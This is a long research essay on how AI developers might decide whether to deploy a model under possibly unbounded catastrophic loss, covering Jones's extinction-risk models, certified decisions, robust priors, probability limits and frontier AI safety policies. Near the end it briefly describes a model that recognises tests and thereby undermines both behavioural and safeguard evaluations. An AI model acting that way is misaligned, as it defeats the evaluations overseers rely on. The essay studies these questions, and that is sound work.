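Jones's 2023 paper shows that the acceptable risk can vary widely even when extinction is a finite loss. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to use it. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up".

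As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further growth. Society should stop accepting the risk when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate here divided by the annual risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption, because it is valued at around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year.

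How soon the value reaches 10 depends on the parameter γ, which measures the curvature of utility. The higher γ is, the less extra consumption adds to the welfare of someone who already has plenty. Utility is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit when γ is 1, but it has an upper limit for any γ above 1.

| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
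| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, the target falls from 10 to 5. The value of a year of life is already above 5, so society should not use the AI at all.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

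| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because utility is already close to its upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they directly offset the risk of death.

All these results treat extinction as a finite loss. The acceptable risks differ because the loss from doing without AI differs. An acceptable risk of 35% means that causing extinction is about twice as bad as wrongly giving up AI. The ratio is about 19 for a risk of 4.9% and about 52 for 1.9%. These ratios are far below 80 million because society in the model gives up AI for good, whereas a developer that holds back one AI system may only delay its benefits. If γ is 1 or less and AI would bring infinite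 consumption, giving up AI is an infinite loss, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

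*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the journal version, addresses the same question. Slides from November 2025 (Jones, 2025) still give an acceptable risk of 33% for logarithmic utility and about 25% for γ = 3 with half the death rate. They also give 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, although the 2023 tables give 4% to 5% for γ = 2.

The 2025 paper on spending assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. In its baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove half of that risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income each year, even if future generations are given no weight.

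### When the size of the ceiling matters

Whether a developer needs to settle these disputes depends on how often dangerous models misbehave in tests. Suppose safe models never show the dangerous behaviour and dangerous ones show it in at least 1% of trials. Deploying a safe model gains 1, and deploying a dangerous one loses M. The developer deploys with probability 1/2 after n clean trials and otherwise holds. Its expected regret is 1/2 if the model is safe and at most 1/2 × 0.99^n × M if it is dangerous. This upper bound equals 1/2 when 0.99^n = 1/M, so n is about 99.5 × ln M.

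Suppose instead that the harm rate p can be arbitrarily small and that deploying loses M × p, as in the running example. The developer then needs about M/3.6 trials to reach the same maximum regret of 1/2, by the earlier calculation for "deploy after a clean run".

| Ceiling M | Clean trials if dangerous models fail at least 1% of the time | Clean trials if the harm rate can be arbitrarily small |
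|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,375 | 278,000 |
| 1 billion | 2,062 | 278 million |
| 1 trillion | 2,750 | 278 billion |

In the middle column, making the ceiling a million times higher only doubles the number of trials. If the developer skips the random draw and always deploys after a clean run, 69 more trials are enough to keep the maximum regret at 1/2.

Counting a trillion future people raised M from 80 million to about 10 billion. If dangerous models fail at least 1% of the time, the evaluation then needs about 480 more trials, so people who disagree about counting future generations could still agree on an evaluation. If the harm rate can be arbitrarily small, the number of trials required rises from 22 million to 2.8 billion. Both are far more than the 100,000 that Kaur considers feasible. With 100,000 trials, the developer would meet the standard only if M were below about 360,000.

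A ceiling is therefore least controversial when the developer has good reason to think dangerous behaviour is common enough to find. Otherwise, the ceiling largely determines the decision, and reasonable people can disagree about where to set it by a factor of a million or more.

### Minimax over a confidence set

A developer can exclude states that would have made the evaluation's results unlikely and apply minimax to the rest, instead of capping the loss. Andrews and Chen (2025) study this method in *Certified Decisions*. They attach a *certificate* to each recommended action, a number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α, whatever the true state. For example, the highest loss the action could cause in any state in a 95% confidence set is a certificate with α = 5%.

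They also prove that a developer who wants certificates of this kind needs only minimax over a confidence set. For any method of choosing actions and certificates, the states in which the certificate would be correct form a valid confidence set. Minimax over that set gives certificates no higher than the original method's, except for an arbitrarily small margin if no action is exactly minimax.

In the running example with D = 300, a developer that has seen 898 clean trials can be 95% confident that p is at most 1/300. Within that range, the expected loss from deploying is at most 1, the same as the loss from holding, so the developer may deploy. Minimax over all harm rates would rule out deploying however many trials the developer ran.

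The certificate does not limit the loss when the confidence set misses the true state. Andrews and Chen consider someone who can take a safe action with a known loss C and who follows a recommendation only if its certificate is at most C. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, this person's expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). When the confidence set contains the true state, following the recommendation loses at most C. When the set misses the true state, which happens with probability at most α, the only limit on the loss is the assumed ceiling of 1.

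If holding loses 1 and the ceiling is M, the bound becomes 1 + α(M − 1). With α = 5%, that is about 16 for M = 300 and about 50,000 for M = 1 million. Lowering α to one in a million would reduce the bound for M = 1 million to about 2. If losses have no ceiling, no positive α gives a finite bound.

The authors suggest that an analyst could prove a certificate's validity by selling insurance against its failure, at a premium of α per unit of cover. The policy pays the same fixed sum whether the loss exceeds the certificate slightly or catastrophically, so it does not limit the uncovered loss.

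The general bound can be much too pessimistic, because it uses only the probability of a miss and ignores which states the set misses. With D = 300 and 898 trials, the highest expected loss is 1.006, not the 16 given by the bound, because a model far more dangerous than the confidence set allows would almost never have a clean run. But the trials put no limit on the severity s, so if s is also unknown, deploying still has an infinite worst case. The developer would have to put a limit on s on other grounds, such as expert judgement, and the developer's expected loss could still be infinite if that judgement had any chance of being wrong.

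### Certificates without a ceiling

Andrews and Chen also offer a guarantee that has no term for a ceiling on the loss and works for some unbounded losses. The actual loss divided by its *E-certificate* averages at most 1 in every state. If someone follows a recommendation only when its E-certificate is at most C, their expected loss is at most 2C.

The certificate is calculated from imaginary $1 bets, one against each state. If a state is true, the bet against it pays at most $1 on average. If the data make the state look implausible, the bet pays a lot. Dividing each state's loss by its bet's payout therefore gives less weight to implausible states, and the certificate is the highest result.

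For the developer, a fair bet against a harm rate p can pay 1/(1 − p)^n after a clean run of n trials and nothing otherwise. The certificate for deploying after a clean run is then the highest value of D × p × (1 − p)^n over all p, which is about 0.37 × D/n. With D = 300, the certificate falls to 1 after 110 clean trials. The developer can then deploy and know that its rule has an expected loss of at most 2 in every state. This takes far fewer trials than the 898 needed for a 95% confidence bound because it limits only the average loss, not how often the loss exceeds 1.

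If severity is unknown, the certificate becomes the highest value of s × p × (1 − p)^n, which is infinite because s has no limit. A different bet can't make it finite, because a payout above 1/(1 − p)^n after a clean run would raise the average payout above $1. The certificate is finite only if the chance of a danger passing the evaluation falls fast enough as its severity rises. A developer whose tests meet that condition doesn't need a ceiling on severity, but for other tests E-certificates don't remove the need for one.

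The condition holds in one of the paper's applications. Andrews and Chen choose among AI models using ratings from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The ratings have no natural maximum, so neither does the regret from picking the wrong model. But rating errors follow a bell curve, which makes large errors extremely unlikely. Among 394 models in August 2026, the method picked Claude Fable 5. The 95% certificate for its regret was about 20 rating points, and the E-certificate was about 7. The two certificates offer different guarantees, so the lower number isn't necessarily the stronger guarantee.

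### Choosing a set of priors

Developers often know something about the probabilities of the states, but not enough to choose a single prior. Under *gamma-minimax*, which the statisticians Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed in the early 1950s, the developer lists all the priors it considers reasonable, then picks the rule whose highest average loss over those priors is as low as possible. This is the Bayes rule if the list contains only one prior, and the minimax rule if it contains every possible prior.

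Suppose that in the one-test example the developer thinks the probability of danger is between 2% and 20%. Over that range, the highest average loss is 2 for "always deploy", 0.98 for "always hold" and 0.48 for "deploy if passed", so the developer should use the test. It doesn't have to decide where in the range the true probability lies. If the range were 2% to 50%, it would include the least favourable prior of 31%, and the developer would return to the minimax rule with its random draw.

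A common way to build such a set is *contamination*. The developer starts with its best prior and allows for the possibility that a small share, ε, of the probability should go somewhere else entirely. The highest average loss of a rule is then:

(1 − ε) × (average loss under the chosen prior) + ε × (highest expected loss in any state)

With a prior of 5% and ε = 10%, "deploy if passed" has a worst-case expected loss of 0.9 × 0.195 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.38, while "always hold" has one of 0.955. Allowing for error in the prior does not change the decision because no loss exceeds 10.

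With unbounded losses, even the smallest contamination would force a developer that is almost certain of its prior to hold. Suppose the rule is "deploy after 10,000 clean trials" and severity has a ceiling M far above 10,000. The rule's highest expected loss is then about 0.37 × M/10,000. A contaminating share of one in a million adds 0.037 to the rule's score if M is a billion and 37 if M is a trillion. With no ceiling, any share adds an infinite amount, as in the earlier mix of average and worst-case loss.

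Some other restrictions on the set keep the answer finite. In Owhadi and Scovel's opening example of worst-case analysis, only an upper limit on the mean is known. If a non-negative quantity has a mean of at most *m*, the probability that it reaches *a* is at most *m*/*a*. The worst distribution puts all its weight on 0 and *a*.

A similar argument works for the developer. If the prior mean of severity is at most μ, the average loss from deploying after n clean trials is at most about 0.37 × μ/n, however severity and the harm rate are related. With μ = 1,000 and n = 10,000, that is 0.037. Being 99% sure that severity is below 1,000 does not bound the average loss, because the other 1% of the probability could be on arbitrarily large severities. Experts usually find that kind of judgement easier to make than one about the mean, but to use the bound, the developer would have to defend a claim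 about the mean when nobody has seen the worst outcomes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a practical method based on sets of priors, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a failure rate is below some target, then calculates which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes its version of the method as a special case of gamma-minimax, applied after the test results are known.

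*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A company might aim for a rate 100 times lower and, before road testing, be 90% confident of having achieved it. How many miles without a fatality would then make it 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers?

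The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target rate and 10% just above the human rate, because unsafe cars are hardest to detect by driving when they are only slightly worse than human drivers. The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe and needs odds of 19 to 1. After n miles without a fatality, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(n × d), where d is the difference between the two rates. Solving for n gives 69 million miles.

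| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million |
| Ordinary 95% confidence bound | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

Prior evidence can thus replace about 200 million miles of driving, if it justifies 90% confidence. The method also prevents an assessor from claiming more than that evidence supports. The company can't become 95% confident that the rate is below its target, however far the cars drive, because its stated beliefs don't exclude a rate exactly equal to the target.

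Salako and Muhammad show how much one can assume by choosing an apparently neutral prior. They ask how many times in a row a program must work before one can be about 99% confident that it will also work the next 46 times. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the answer is 4,602. If they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and spread the probability within each range in the least favourable way, the answer rises to 46,861.

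A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that taking the least favourable prior for a confidence bound and using it to calculate something else, such as an expected failure rate, leads to unjustified optimism. A developer that cares about expected loss therefore has to redo the calculation for expected loss.

The method would fail if severity were unbounded. It gives finite answers for failure rates because a rate can't exceed 1, and Salako and Muhammad's general formulation assumes that the unknown quantity lies in a bounded range. If a developer is 99.9% sure that severity is below 1,000, the other 0.1% of the probability can lie at any higher severity under the least favourable prior, so the average loss has no upper limit.

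### Growth conditions in robust optimisation

*Distributionally robust optimisation* starts from a reference distribution, often that of the observed data, and minimises the highest average loss over all distributions close to it. Whether that highest average is finite depends on how the developer measures closeness.

A popular measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share q of the probability over a distance d counts as q × d^r, where r is usually 1 or 2. If total movement is limited to ρ, a share of ρ/d^r can move a distance d. If the loss there is L(d), this adds ρ × L(d)/d^r to the average loss. The average stays bounded only if L(d) grows no faster than d^r.

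| Loss at distance d | Cost proportional to d | Cost proportional to d² |
|---|---|---|
| d | Finite | Finite |
| d² | Infinite | Finite |
| 2^d | Infinite | Infinite |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) states a general theorem of this kind, which also requires the reference distribution to have a finite average cost. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a similar growth condition to bound the effect of small changes in the distribution. If the loss grows too fast, the usual way of solving the problem also fails, because the simpler problem that solvers rely on is no longer equivalent to the original. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) reports this result and credits it to Gao and Kleywegt.

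For convex losses on an unbounded range, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an exact formula when the transport cost is proportional to distance. With a budget of ρ, the highest average loss equals the sample average plus ρ times the steepest slope of the loss. Suppose the developer records the loss in each trial and measures distance in units of loss, so the slope is 1. If no trial produces a loss, the sample average is 0 and the highest average loss is ρ. The developer should then deploy if ρ is below 1.

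This answer is finite, but it restates the developer's assumption about how far the true mean could be from the sample mean. The developer can't choose ρ from the trials alone, because that would give a valid upper confidence bound on the mean loss, which Bahadur and Savage proved impossible without further assumptions.

The units used to measure severity also matter. If the developer uses powers of ten, which is natural for quantities that might be a thousand or a trillion, the loss grows exponentially with distance. The highest average loss is then infinite for any positive budget, even though the possible states and their losses have not changed.

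Another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, depends on how much a distribution changes the probability of each outcome, but not on how far apart the outcomes are. A limit on this divergence excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the reference distribution. If the reference is a run with no failures, the highest average loss within the limit is therefore 0, however bad an unseen failure could be.

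If the reference is a prior with a long tail, this measure has the opposite problem. The highest average loss is finite only if the average of e^(tL), where L is the loss, is finite for some positive t. A power-law tail fails this test even when its mean is finite. In the earlier example with p = 0.01 and a = 2, deploying had an average loss of 0.02. A divergence of 0.01 is enough to raise the probability of a severity above one million from one in a trillion to about one in 2,000. This adds at least 5 to the average loss, so the developer should hold.

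## Limiting the probability of catastrophe instead of weighing its loss

A developer that caps the loss or restricts the priors has to make some assumption about how bad a catastrophe could be. It could instead limit only the probability of catastrophe. It would first exclude every option for which it can't show that this probability is below a chosen limit, then pick the remaining option with the lowest ordinary loss, meaning the average loss from everything short of a catastrophe.

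Suppose a developer has three options. Holding the model carries some risk because thieves might steal it.

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 |
| Hold | 1 in a billion | 1 |

With a limit of one in a million on the probability of catastrophe, the developer can't choose general release, and restricted release has a lower ordinary loss than holding. The calculation uses the catastrophe's probability, which can't exceed 1, and not its severity, so it still works when the loss is unbounded.

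### Capping one error and minimising the other

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used the same idea in their theory of hypothesis testing, published in 1933. A statistician limits the probability of one kind of error, then chooses, among the tests that meet this limit, the one with the lowest probability of the other kind.

For example, suppose a developer treats any model with a harm rate of at least 1% as dangerous, runs 1,000 trials and wants at most a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous model. If it deploys only models with no failures, it easily meets this limit but withholds 63% of models with a harm rate of 0.1%. If it allows up to four failures, it withholds only 0.4% of those safer models, and its chance of deploying a model with a harm rate of 1% is 2.9%. Allowing five failures would raise that chance to 6.6%, above the limit.

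This is the test-based rule that Manski and Tetenov criticised because its error rates ignore the size of the losses. Ignoring the losses is a weakness when they are known, but it is the rule's main attraction when nobody can agree on the loss from a catastrophe.

A cap on this error is different from a limit on the probability of catastrophe, because the 2.9% applies only if the model is dangerous. If 5% of models are dangerous and a deployed dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.029 × 0.01, or about 1 in 70,000. To calculate this, the developer needs a prior probability that the model is dangerous and an estimate of how likely a dangerous model is to cause a catastrophe once deployed.

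### Putting catastrophe first

The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches proposed a stricter rule in 2021 as an interpretation of the precautionary principle. They give each outcome two scores, as Stefánsson explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024). The first score is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision maker compares options by their average first score and uses the second only to break a tie. Philosophers call this ordering *lexical* because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

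The average first score is minus the probability of catastrophe, so this rule minimises that probability instead of capping it. In the table, the developer would hold the model, however large the benefits of a restricted release were. Exact ties in the probability of catastrophe are rare, so ordinary losses would hardly ever affect the choice.

The lexical rule is more useful as a fallback when no option meets the limit. Suppose deploying a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and withholding it has a 1 in 100 chance of allowing one, because the model would help to stop an attack. Minimax can't choose between the two options because both losses are unbounded, but a developer that trusts these probabilities can choose deployment, which has the lower chance of catastrophe.

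Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule partly on the grounds that people who face a possible catastrophe often can't determine the probabilities and losses precisely enough to calculate an expected loss. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh even the slightest chance of a catastrophe, but accepts that someone using the rule might make better decisions in practice.

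### How the loss returns

Choosing a limit on the probability of catastrophe implicitly puts a number on the loss, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Suppose that deploying a model instead of withholding it gains 1 and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of M. A developer that minimised expected loss would deploy if the probability of catastrophe was below 1/M. A limit of one in a million therefore gives the same decision as setting M at a million.

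If holding costs $1 billion, that limit is equivalent to valuing a catastrophe at $1 quadrillion. The earlier valuation of $80 quadrillion for everyone alive would require a limit of one in 80 million. As M grows without bound, the limit falls to zero, and no test can show that a system meets it.

However, a fixed limit isn't equivalent to a fixed M. If another model has benefits 100 times as large, a developer who applies the same limit treats a catastrophe as 100 times as bad, which is hard to justify as a judgment about losses. The practical case for a limit is that people can sometimes agree on one without agreeing on why, and can compare it with limits in other fields.

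### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Each of these limits applies to a particular event over a particular unit of exposure.

| Field | Limit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core |
| UK nuclear power | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |

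*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the aviation and UK figures, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the figure for core damage. The aviation limit covers only failures of the aircraft, not other causes of crashes. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. US regulators also say that the risk of death from reactor accidents should be at most 0.1% of the risk people face from other accidents.

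*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes *individual risk*, the annual probability that one person dies, from *societal risk*, the probability of an event that kills many people. A limit on individual risk is a poor model for AI catastrophes because it doesn't account for how many people die at once. If an event has a one in a million chance of killing everyone each year, each person's annual risk of dying in it is also one in a million. The UK limit would be the same for that event as for an accident that threatened a single neighbour of the plant.

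### The dispute over collider safety

Physicists had to consider a limit on the probability of global catastrophe when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to open a particle collider, RHIC. Some people feared that it could create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Most physicists thought the theoretical arguments against this were convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group put the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 1 in 50 million. The other gave several bounds, the weakest being 1 in 100,000.

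Both groups at first described such figures as reassuring. Kent (2003) disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. With 6 billion people alive, a probability of 1 in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

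Kent then derived a limit from UK policy on radioactive waste, which treated an annual risk of more than one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about 10^(−15) per year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10^(−22).

These limits apply to the bounds on the risk, and Kent stresses that the actual risk may well have been zero. Kent also concedes that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit. But the two limits differ by a factor of 10 million only because one counts future generations. People who disagree about how large a loss extinction would be will therefore disagree about the limit.

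Others at the laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. The test avoids putting a value on extinction. Kent objects that one risk does not excuse another that people could easily avoid. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

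Mistakes about units also affected the debate. The first group claimed that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade would make the Earth's destruction more likely than not over that time.

### Limits for frontier AI

AI policies rarely limit the probability of catastrophe directly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. A capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out other factors that affect its probability, such as the number and motives of attackers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats limits on estimated risk as one useful criterion among several.

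Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, expressed as both a probability and a severity. A company without such a statement sets its limit implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, so outsiders can't easily see the limit or notice when the company relaxes it. None of the 12 policies they assessed combined probability and severity in this way, and none described a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

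Some companies have defined severe harm without making clear what probability of it they would accept. xAI's policy on misuse defined a severe event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also defines severe harm in deaths and dollars.

The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies to set clear and measurable thresholds for each risk they identify, justify them and add safety margins, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the Code with company policies. Companies choose these thresholds themselves. California's SB 53 also relies on limits that companies set, because it penalises developers for breaking their own policies.

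The same comparison shows that a number in a policy need not be a probability of catastrophe. In August 2025, xAI set limits of 1 in 20 on how often a model answers restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and 1 in 2 on how often it is dishonest on the MASK test. Both are test scores, and xAI did not link them to any particular path to disaster. OpenAI's most precise threshold concerns capability, and a model crosses it by making a generation of AI progress happen in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

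Google's April 2026 policy also gives no probability. Google judges whether precautions are proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". For one level of misalignment risk, it can accept a model that is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is closer to a limit on probability, but "very unlikely" is as vague here as in Anthropic's risk report.

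Many developers also judge risk relative to a baseline, such as their previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the 25th could be almost ten times as risky as the first without breaking the rule. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would eventually stop the series.

### What a limit demands of an evaluation

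To be 95% confident that a model's harm rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million independent trials without a failure, by the rule of three. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. With Kaur's feasible maximum of 100,000 trials, the developer could at best show that the rate is below about 1 in 33,000.

The developer could instead limit the probability, calculated before the evaluation, that a model has a clean run and then misbehaves in a given use. By the earlier calculation, this probability is at most about 0.37/n, so it falls below one in a million after about 370,000 trials. This guarantee applies to the rule and does not give 95% confidence about the particular model that passed.

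Both calculations concern a single use. If a billion uses each have a one in a million chance of harmful behaviour, the developer should expect 1,000 harmful cases. If 1 in 10,000 of these led to a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 10%. Keeping that probability below one in a million would require a harm rate of 10^(−11), and demonstrating that rate would take about 300 billion trials with no harmful behaviour.

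Aircraft makers have the same difficulty. Showing by test flights alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers therefore rely partly on arguments about components. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours should both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can use this reasoning to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by testing, but only if the systems are independent.

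### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possible flaw alone contributes a probability of one in a million. The total probability is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

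Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

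The collider debate is another example. The argument behind the bound of 1 in 50 million had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. RHIC had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect. People can only observe a universe where their planet has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The corrected bound was lower than the original, but the physicists could not have known that beforehand.

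According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN physicist later put the probability of a black-hole disaster at a newer collider below 10^(−40) in spoken remarks. The chance of a flaw in the reasoning is far larger. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high for an argument meant to rule out a global catastrophe.

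An error in a moderate estimate could as easily make the true probability lower as higher, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be much higher and hardly any lower. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel.

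If an AI developer limits the probability of catastrophe to 1 in a million, the chance that its safety case is flawed could determine whether it meets that limit. Suppose the safety case puts the probability at 1 in a billion but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the probability would be 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then about 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. If the developer added a second, independent argument that was equally reliable, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total would fall to about 1 in 10 million, below the limit.

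Independence is again difficult to establish, because a model that recognises tests could undermine both a test of dangerous behaviour and a test of its safeguards. The developer would do better to combine arguments that could not share a flaw, such as one based on what the model is unable to do and one based on physical barriers to the harm.

### Unequal catastrophes and sharp lines

A single limit on the probability of catastrophe treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose one release has a two-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With a limit of one in a million, the developer must reject the first and may choose the second, although the expected number of deaths is 0.02 for the first and 7,200 for the second.

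A developer could avoid this by setting lower probability limits for worse catastrophes, such as a limit one-tenth as high for an event ten times as deadly. The developer would then need a scale of severity again. If severity had no ceiling, limits that fell only in this proportion would still allow an infinite average loss, as in the earlier example with a tail exponent of 1.

A limit can also make a trivial difference decisive. If the limit is one in a million, a model with a 0.99 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe may be deployed, but one with a 1.01 in a million chance may not, even if the second model would save millions of lives. Stefánsson gives the example of a government that has decided against a lockdown when an unreliable expert predicts one more patient in intensive care than other experts do. If that patient brings the total to the number defined as catastrophic, the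 lexical rule requires a lockdown at any economic cost.

Making the probability limit vague doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that adding one in a billion to the probability of catastrophe never makes an acceptable release unacceptable. In a long series of versions, each slightly riskier and more useful than the one before, the developer should then prefer each version to its predecessor. But the final version may have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the developer should also prefer the first version to the final one, which makes its preferences circular. If the developer instead refuses to choose whenever the answer is unclear, it may have no permitted option.

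This objection weakens the claim that a limit describes what matters more than it weakens the case for using a limit as a policy. Any enforceable rule has a cut-off, and a company under commercial pressure may keep to a sharp line better than to a balance of costs and benefits. The UK's two nuclear limits are a reasonable compromise. An operator can't use benefits to justify a risk above the upper limit, and it has to reduce a risk between the two limits as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could adopt the same system, but it would need some estimate of the loss to decide what is reasonable between the limits.

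### How grouping changes the answer

Suppose a model has a 0.6 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each of three ways: a cyberattack, a biological weapon and a loss of human control. Each risk is below a limit of one in a million, but if the three catastrophes are mutually exclusive, the total risk of 1.8 in a million exceeds the limit. This matters because company policies usually set separate thresholds for each kind of danger, as does the EU's Code.

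The limit should apply to the total probability that any catastrophe occurs. The developer still has to decide whether that total covers a single model or every model it releases in a year, since small risks add up.

Grouping outcomes causes more trouble for people who ignore small risks altogether. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a pile of 10 million pills, most of which cure headaches and ten of which are deadly. Someone who ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 5 million can't ignore the 1 in a million chance of handing a friend a deadly pill. But if they list each deadly pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and they can ignore all ten. If they also list every harmless pill separately, they ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to compare.

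Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than outcomes that are improbable. A crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need a special explanation, but picking a deadly pill at random would not. The answer in the pill example therefore stays the same however finely one divides the outcomes, but a developer can't measure abnormality by running trials. A rare harmful answer that a model produces by chance would also need no special explanation, so the developer couldn't ignore it, however improbable it was.

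### Ignoring small probabilities

A developer who limits the probability of catastrophe still ignores some risks. Among options that meet the limit, the developer compares only ordinary losses, even if one option is a thousand times as likely as another to lead to a catastrophe. Ignoring small probabilities has the same effect below the threshold, but above it the developer would weigh the catastrophic loss, whereas a limit forbids the option.

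Ignoring the most severe outcomes can make an infinite average loss finite. In the earlier example, the harm rate is 0.01, the probability of a severity above x is x^(−a), and holding has a loss of 1. Suppose the developer ignores the worst severities up to a chosen total probability, which avoids the grouping problem because the threshold applies to the total. The average loss from deploying is then as follows.

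| Total probability ignored | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.14 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.21 | 10 million |

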